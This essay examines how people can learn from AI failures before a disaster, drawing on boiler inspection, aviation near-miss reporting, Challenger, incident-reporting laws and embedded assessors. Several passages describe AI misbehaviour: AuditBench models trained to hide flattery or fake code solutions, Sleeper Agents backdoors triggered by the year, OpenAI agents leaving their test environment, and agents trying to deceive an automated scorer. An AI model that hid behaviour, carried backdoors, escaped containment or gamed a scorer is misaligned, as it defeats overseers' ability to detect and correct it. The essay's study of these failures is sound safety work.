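Developers are releasing models quickly. Mowshowitz (2026) listed recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in *AI #195*, the 19 November issue of his weekly newsletter. He thought superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued.

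AI is also speeding up some safety research. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best idea from experienced human researchers, and cost about $4 an hour to run. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people had up to eight hours to write down an idea but could not test and improve it. Even so, a company could afford to run thousands of them at once.

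The agents were quick partly because the failures were quick to measure. Chen and colleagues warned that harder failures may appear only when a model works for days, and that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. If each trial took a week instead of about an hour, five agents working in parallel would need 30 weeks to try 150 methods. By then the developer might have replaced the model. More agents would shorten the search, but each trial would still take a week.

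Wentworth also doubted that people could rely on help from AI, because they may be unable to judge its advice. In a story in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, a medieval lord watches a stranger make gunpowder. One AI adviser warns that the powder will explode, another gives a harmless explanation, and the lord does not know enough to tell which is right. Christiano thought that in almost every field, checking an idea is much easier than having it. The results of Chen and colleagues support Christiano where good tests exist, but they do not resolve Wentworth's problem for dangers that nobody has learned to test for.

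A correct diagnosis does not make anyone safer until somebody acts on it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) covers a critical review of the ledger by the security company VulnCheck. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers but that had no recorded fix. Only about 4 per cent of the total had been marked as fixed.

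Software flaws should be easy to learn from, since each report concerns a particular program that somebody can correct. The AI had made detection much faster, but people still had to check each report, write a fix and get it to users. The backlog may be less dangerous than it looks, because some of the reports may have been recent and, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026), attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws. A capable AI system trying to break into a network might exploit a larger share.

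The backlog is a poor guide to how fast developers can correct their own models. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within three days, and every ChatGPT user got the change. The backlog is a better guide to the defences Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, because those depend on thousands of organisations acting separately. Parliament took more than 80 years to regulate factory boilers after a committee identified inspection as a remedy for boiler explosions on ships. Software maintainers are much faster, but new AI models arrive within months.

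Developers can also give themselves more time by slowing down. OpenAI paused some of its training in July 2026 and again in September, which suggests that a company can stop when it has a strong enough reason. Yudkowsky objected that other developers would catch up. According to the March 2026 reply to Wentworth, competition would have to ease a great deal before developers could take small enough steps. A pause at one company lets its staff apply what they have learned, but it does little for a hospital with unrepaired software if the company's competitors keep releasing stronger models.

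## Learning before a disaster: tests, near misses and investigations

People can sometimes learn from failures before a disaster happens. They can run trials in which failure does little harm, study near misses, and let outsiders examine evidence that only the developer would otherwise see. People have long disagreed about how much of this to do before using a new technology, and they were already citing the steam engine as an example in 1979.

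### The case for trial and error

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within days, in *Trial Without Error*, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) defended learning from such accidents. He thought that refusing all risk was itself dangerous, and he objected to requiring proof that a new technology will do no harm before anyone uses it. "Certainly the steam engine would never have survived such a test", he wrote. He argued that nobody can provide that proof, and that the attempt uses up money and effort people will need when something unexpected happens.

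Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) developed this into a general theory. It contrasted anticipation, which means preventing dangers before they appear, with resilience, which means recovering from them and learning. According to Short's review *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Otherwise, he thought they should try things "in small doses" and correct their mistakes.

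By that rule, people should rely on resilience for advanced AI, because they can neither predict its failures well nor be sure of the remedies. But the rule leaves out whether people would survive a mistake. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) acknowledged in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if a slight error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Wildavsky's case for trial and error therefore assumes that the damage from failures is limited.

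Wildavsky also argued that society keeps getting safer even though people keep introducing new hazards, so the benefits of new technologies must outweigh their dangers. Short thought this went too far. Some of the improvement came from scientists and governments that searched for hazards, which is closer to anticipation. The argument also suffers from survivorship bias, because only a society that has survived its hazards can look back on its safety record.

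### Making trial and error safe

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) offered an alternative to choosing between the two. They studied how the United States had handled toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and global warming. They concluded that trial and error works well when mistakes are bearable and clear evidence of them arrives soon. When one of these conditions is missing, they advised trying to supply it. That means limiting the damage first if mistakes could be severe, running a controlled pilot if causes are tangled, and trying several approaches at once if evidence arrives slowly, as the Manhattan Project did with ways of enriching uranium.

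Their best example was recombinant DNA research, in which biologists splice genes from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s many people feared that this would create new epidemic diseases. The US National Institutes of Health banned six classes of experiment and allowed the rest only in secure laboratories, using organisms unlikely to survive outside. Researchers then tested some of the worst cases. Because the results were reassuring, the institutes gradually relaxed the rules and eventually dropped all the bans.

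Nuclear power was harder because engineers could not be sure of containing an accident in a large reactor, and deliberately melting one down would have shown only one of the many courses a meltdown could take. So they tested parts of the problem. In 1985, for example, researchers in Idaho cut off the coolant to a small reactor to see what radioactive material it released. Morone and Woodhouse acknowledged that recombinant DNA was the easiest of their five cases, because researchers could contain the hazard and test it.

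AI is easier to test than a reactor, since developers can run the same model thousands of times at little cost. It is harder to contain than a weakened bacterium, as OpenAI found when its agents left their test environment. Different remedies also supply different conditions:

| Missing condition | What people can do | Example from boilers | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Hold trials where failure does little harm | Testing with cold water | Isolating agents and limiting their access |
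| Frequent | Cause failures on purpose and count near misses | Hartford's counts of defects | Training models to have a known fault |
| Observable | Give outsiders access and require reports | Internal inspections | Assessors who work inside a developer |
| Attributable | Experiment, and investigate independently | Bursting a boiler in a quarry | The inquiry by METR and Redwood researchers |

### Models with a planted fault

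Researchers deliberately make some models faulty and call them "model organisms", after the animals biologists breed to study a disease. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can check whether an investigator finds it and whether a repair removes it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They taught each behaviour in two ways, by training on either example conversations or documents that described the model as behaving that way. The models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also used two methods of training them not to. This produced four models for each behaviour, one for each combination of methods.

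The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool set, or 896 runs per tool set. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Runs that found the behaviour |
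|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Changing the model's internal states to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Reports from a general-purpose automated audit | 30.9% |
| A helper that wrote varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A helper that wrote varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Some tools made the investigator perform worse. Models that the researchers had pushed towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, which wasted the investigator's time. The investigator also never tried one useful tool in two-thirds of its runs when it had to write its own passages for the model to continue.

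One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely revealed this, but when a helper had the model write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, an investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tried a new tool only on the easy models would be far too confident in it.

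These rates could be higher or lower in a real audit. Ten guesses is generous. Every model had a fault to find, so the experiment does not show how often the investigator would report a fault in a sound model. Narrow training of this kind also tends to leave traces inside a model, which may make planted faults easier to find than faults that arise on their own. But a stronger investigator would probably do better than Haiku.

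Researchers also use faulty models to test repairs. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training the models on examples meant to provoke the fault taught some of them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the fault better. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested consistency training on four kinds of faulty model and found that it can make misalignment harder to remove. Chen and colleagues had more success with ten well-known failures, but they could measure all ten directly.

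Results from models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a fault may not carry over to faults that arise naturally. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that findings about such a model's internals depend strongly and unpredictably on how the fault was trained in. It recommends checking that the model's internal activity and written reasoning look natural before drawing conclusions from the model.

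### Why this is not a proof test

The cold-water test pressurized the same boiler that would later carry steam, whereas a planted fault tests the inspector. The closest equivalent for boilers would have been to give Hartford's inspectors lap joints with known hidden cracks. The inspectors would probably have missed many of the cracks, and the company could have measured this weakness before the Brockton explosion.

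Developers test the models they intend to release, but they have no agreed way to overload one. A boiler that passed the cold-water test had a known margin on that day, because stress rises in proportion to pressure. Nobody has a similar unit for the temptation or freedom a model faces, or a formula linking either to misbehaviour. A model that stays honest through a 10-hour task may not stay honest through a 15-hour one. Researchers can make tests harsher, but they cannot say how much harsher the tests are than real use.

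### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by asking pilots to report near misses. Many distrusted the request because the FAA could also punish them. In 1976 NASA, which had no power over pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew submit reports, and NASA's analysts remove the names, look for patterns and warn the industry about urgent hazards. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or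 suspension, though accidents and crimes are excluded. NASA has received more than two million reports.

This reporting provides more failures to learn from without making flying more dangerous, and it spreads lessons between competitors. Because it is voluntary, though, the reports, like METR's list of AI incidents, are useful for finding causes but not for calculating a failure rate.

A near-miss reporting system for AI would face further problems. A pilot usually knows about a near miss because he was there, but an AI agent's near miss may be recorded in a log that nobody reads. It would also be difficult to keep reports anonymous. There are so few leading developers that an engineer who described an unusual near miss might reveal the company and perhaps the team. Some details could also help attackers. A neutral organisation could still collect reports, share the technical lessons and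 withhold the rest, as long as the law protected the people who sent them.

### Challenger

Near misses help only if people treat them as warnings. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had found rings damaged by gas after several earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable.

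Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, described how far this reasoning went. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring a third of the way through, and NASA officials took this to mean a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that something was wrong. Because nobody understood the erosion, surviving it did not show a real margin, unlike a cold-water test, in which a boiler withstood a load it was designed for.

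The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that freezing weather might stop the rings from sealing. Managers looked at the temperatures of the flights with damage and saw no clear pattern, because damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather. They left out the flights without damage. The commission put these back in and found damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of 20 flights at 66°F or warmer. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is:

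C(7,4) ÷ C(24,4) = 35 ÷ 10,626 ≈ 0.003

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k flights from n. The result is about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose where to divide the flights after seeing the data. Even so, NASA had enough near misses to see the danger, and its managers missed it because they counted failures without also counting the flights that had none.

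The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this process the normalization of deviance. People break a safety standard, nothing terrible happens, and the breach gradually becomes the new standard. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) see a similar pattern in many disasters, where people knew about the hazard but the organisation did not act.

### Whether AI developers are repeating the pattern

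Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's idea to AI companies. They studied Challenger, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and identified four causes of drift that they also see in AI development:

- **Pressure to produce.** Competition puts the burden of proof on those who want to delay a release.
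- **Reassurance from past success.** Each model released without disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next.
- **Information that does not travel.** What safety staff find may not reach the people who decide on a release.
- **Weak independent oversight.** Developers write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety policies, much as Boeing's employees did certification work for the FAA.

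OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face attack, but what some staff knew did not reach the leaders who restarted the tests. Kasneci and Kasneci write that an organisation can keep human reviewers who no longer have the time, evidence or authority to challenge a system.

OpenAI's pauses in training after the attack look more like learning than drift. Barkett and colleagues concede that much of their evidence fits either reading. To distinguish the two, they suggest checking whether companies revise their safety policies after new safety findings or after moves by competitors, but they have not yet done this. All three of their historical cases ended in disaster, so they cannot be used to estimate how often drift leads to disaster.

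The comparison is also weaker because engineers could recover a booster and measure how deeply gas had eroded the ring, whereas AI researchers often disagree about whether odd behaviour is damage at all. A company that treated every oddity as a warning would never release anything. A better test is whether a small failure could lead to a large one. An agent that bypasses its isolation to fetch a file resembles an eroded ring much more than an agent that gets a date wrong does.

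In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and argued that differences between two technologies can also be instructive. The differences between boilers and AI suggest that AI developers should decide before a test which results would count as a breach, since they may not agree afterwards. Barkett and colleagues also want each stage of a release to require positive evidence of safety, and want people who do not answer to those pressing to go ahead to have the power to stop it.

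### Laws on reporting AI incidents

Some governments now require AI developers to report incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
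- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

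New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended in 2026, follows California's law closely but sets a shorter deadline. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

| Law | Deadline for a report | Position in December 2026 |
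|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
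| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for disrupted infrastructure | Duties for these systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the postponed European dates. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and policing.

The attack on Hugging Face shows a gap in the American definitions. Nobody died or was injured, and nobody has reported damage close to $1 billion. Only California's fourth category could apply, and whether it does is arguable, because the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer rather than OpenAI's staff. So the most serious escape OpenAI has found might not have been reportable. The steamboat law of 1852, by contrast, also covered near misses.

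SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also publish a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents reported to it. But other developers would learn little from a summary that leaves out most of the technical detail. None of these laws sets up investigations like those of Britain's Board of Trade.

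### Assessors inside the companies

Two developers have voluntarily given outsiders access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

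OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements improve on what was usual a few months earlier. In January, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used private information. They proposed four levels of assurance but judged the top two beyond anyone's present ability. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which stand to gain from more auditing.

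An assessor already embedded in a company might see an early warning, ask why a test is continuing, and know which records to save. The METR and Redwood investigators could not help in this way because they arrived after the attack and studied a period that OpenAI had chosen.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, however. Bank examiners work for regulators that can order a bank to change what it does, whereas METR's staff can only report what they find, and they need the company's continued consent. Redactions could remove technical detail that other developers need, even if they leave the main conclusion intact. METR now works inside both companies, so it can compare them, but any blind spot it has will affect both.

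### What AI insurers can do

Some AI insurers hope to combine cover with inspection, as boiler insurers did. The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up, publishes a safety standard for AI agents, has agents tested against it, and arranges insurance for businesses that meet it. This could work for failures that are common, limited and easy to price, such as an agent giving customers the wrong refund or deleting a client's files. An insurer would see claims from many businesses and could learn which precautions reduce them.

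Such a business depends on claims arriving separately. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It can expect ten claims a year, costing $10 million. If the claims are independent, $20 million will be enough in more than 99 years out of 100. Now suppose that all the companies use the same AI model, and that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fault that affects them all at once. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but a single fault would cost the insurer $10 billion. Boiler insurers rarely faced the risk of so many claims at once.

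The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Brundage and colleagues urged governments to settle such requests quickly, and to require AI developers that sell to them to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. If a policy's terms are unclear, a company may not know whether it is insured, and its insurer has little reason to inspect it.

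The leading developers have little insurance compared with the harm legislators worry about. The *Financial Times* also reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, although one of its sources thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the damage threshold in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. An insurer whose liability is capped at $300 million has no financial reason to pay for inspections that would only prevent losses above that amount.

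The United States faced a similar difficulty with nuclear power. In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act combined private insurance with government cover and capped what reactor owners could owe after an accident. This made reactors insurable, but owners would not bear the full cost of the worst accidents, so the government still had to regulate safety directly.
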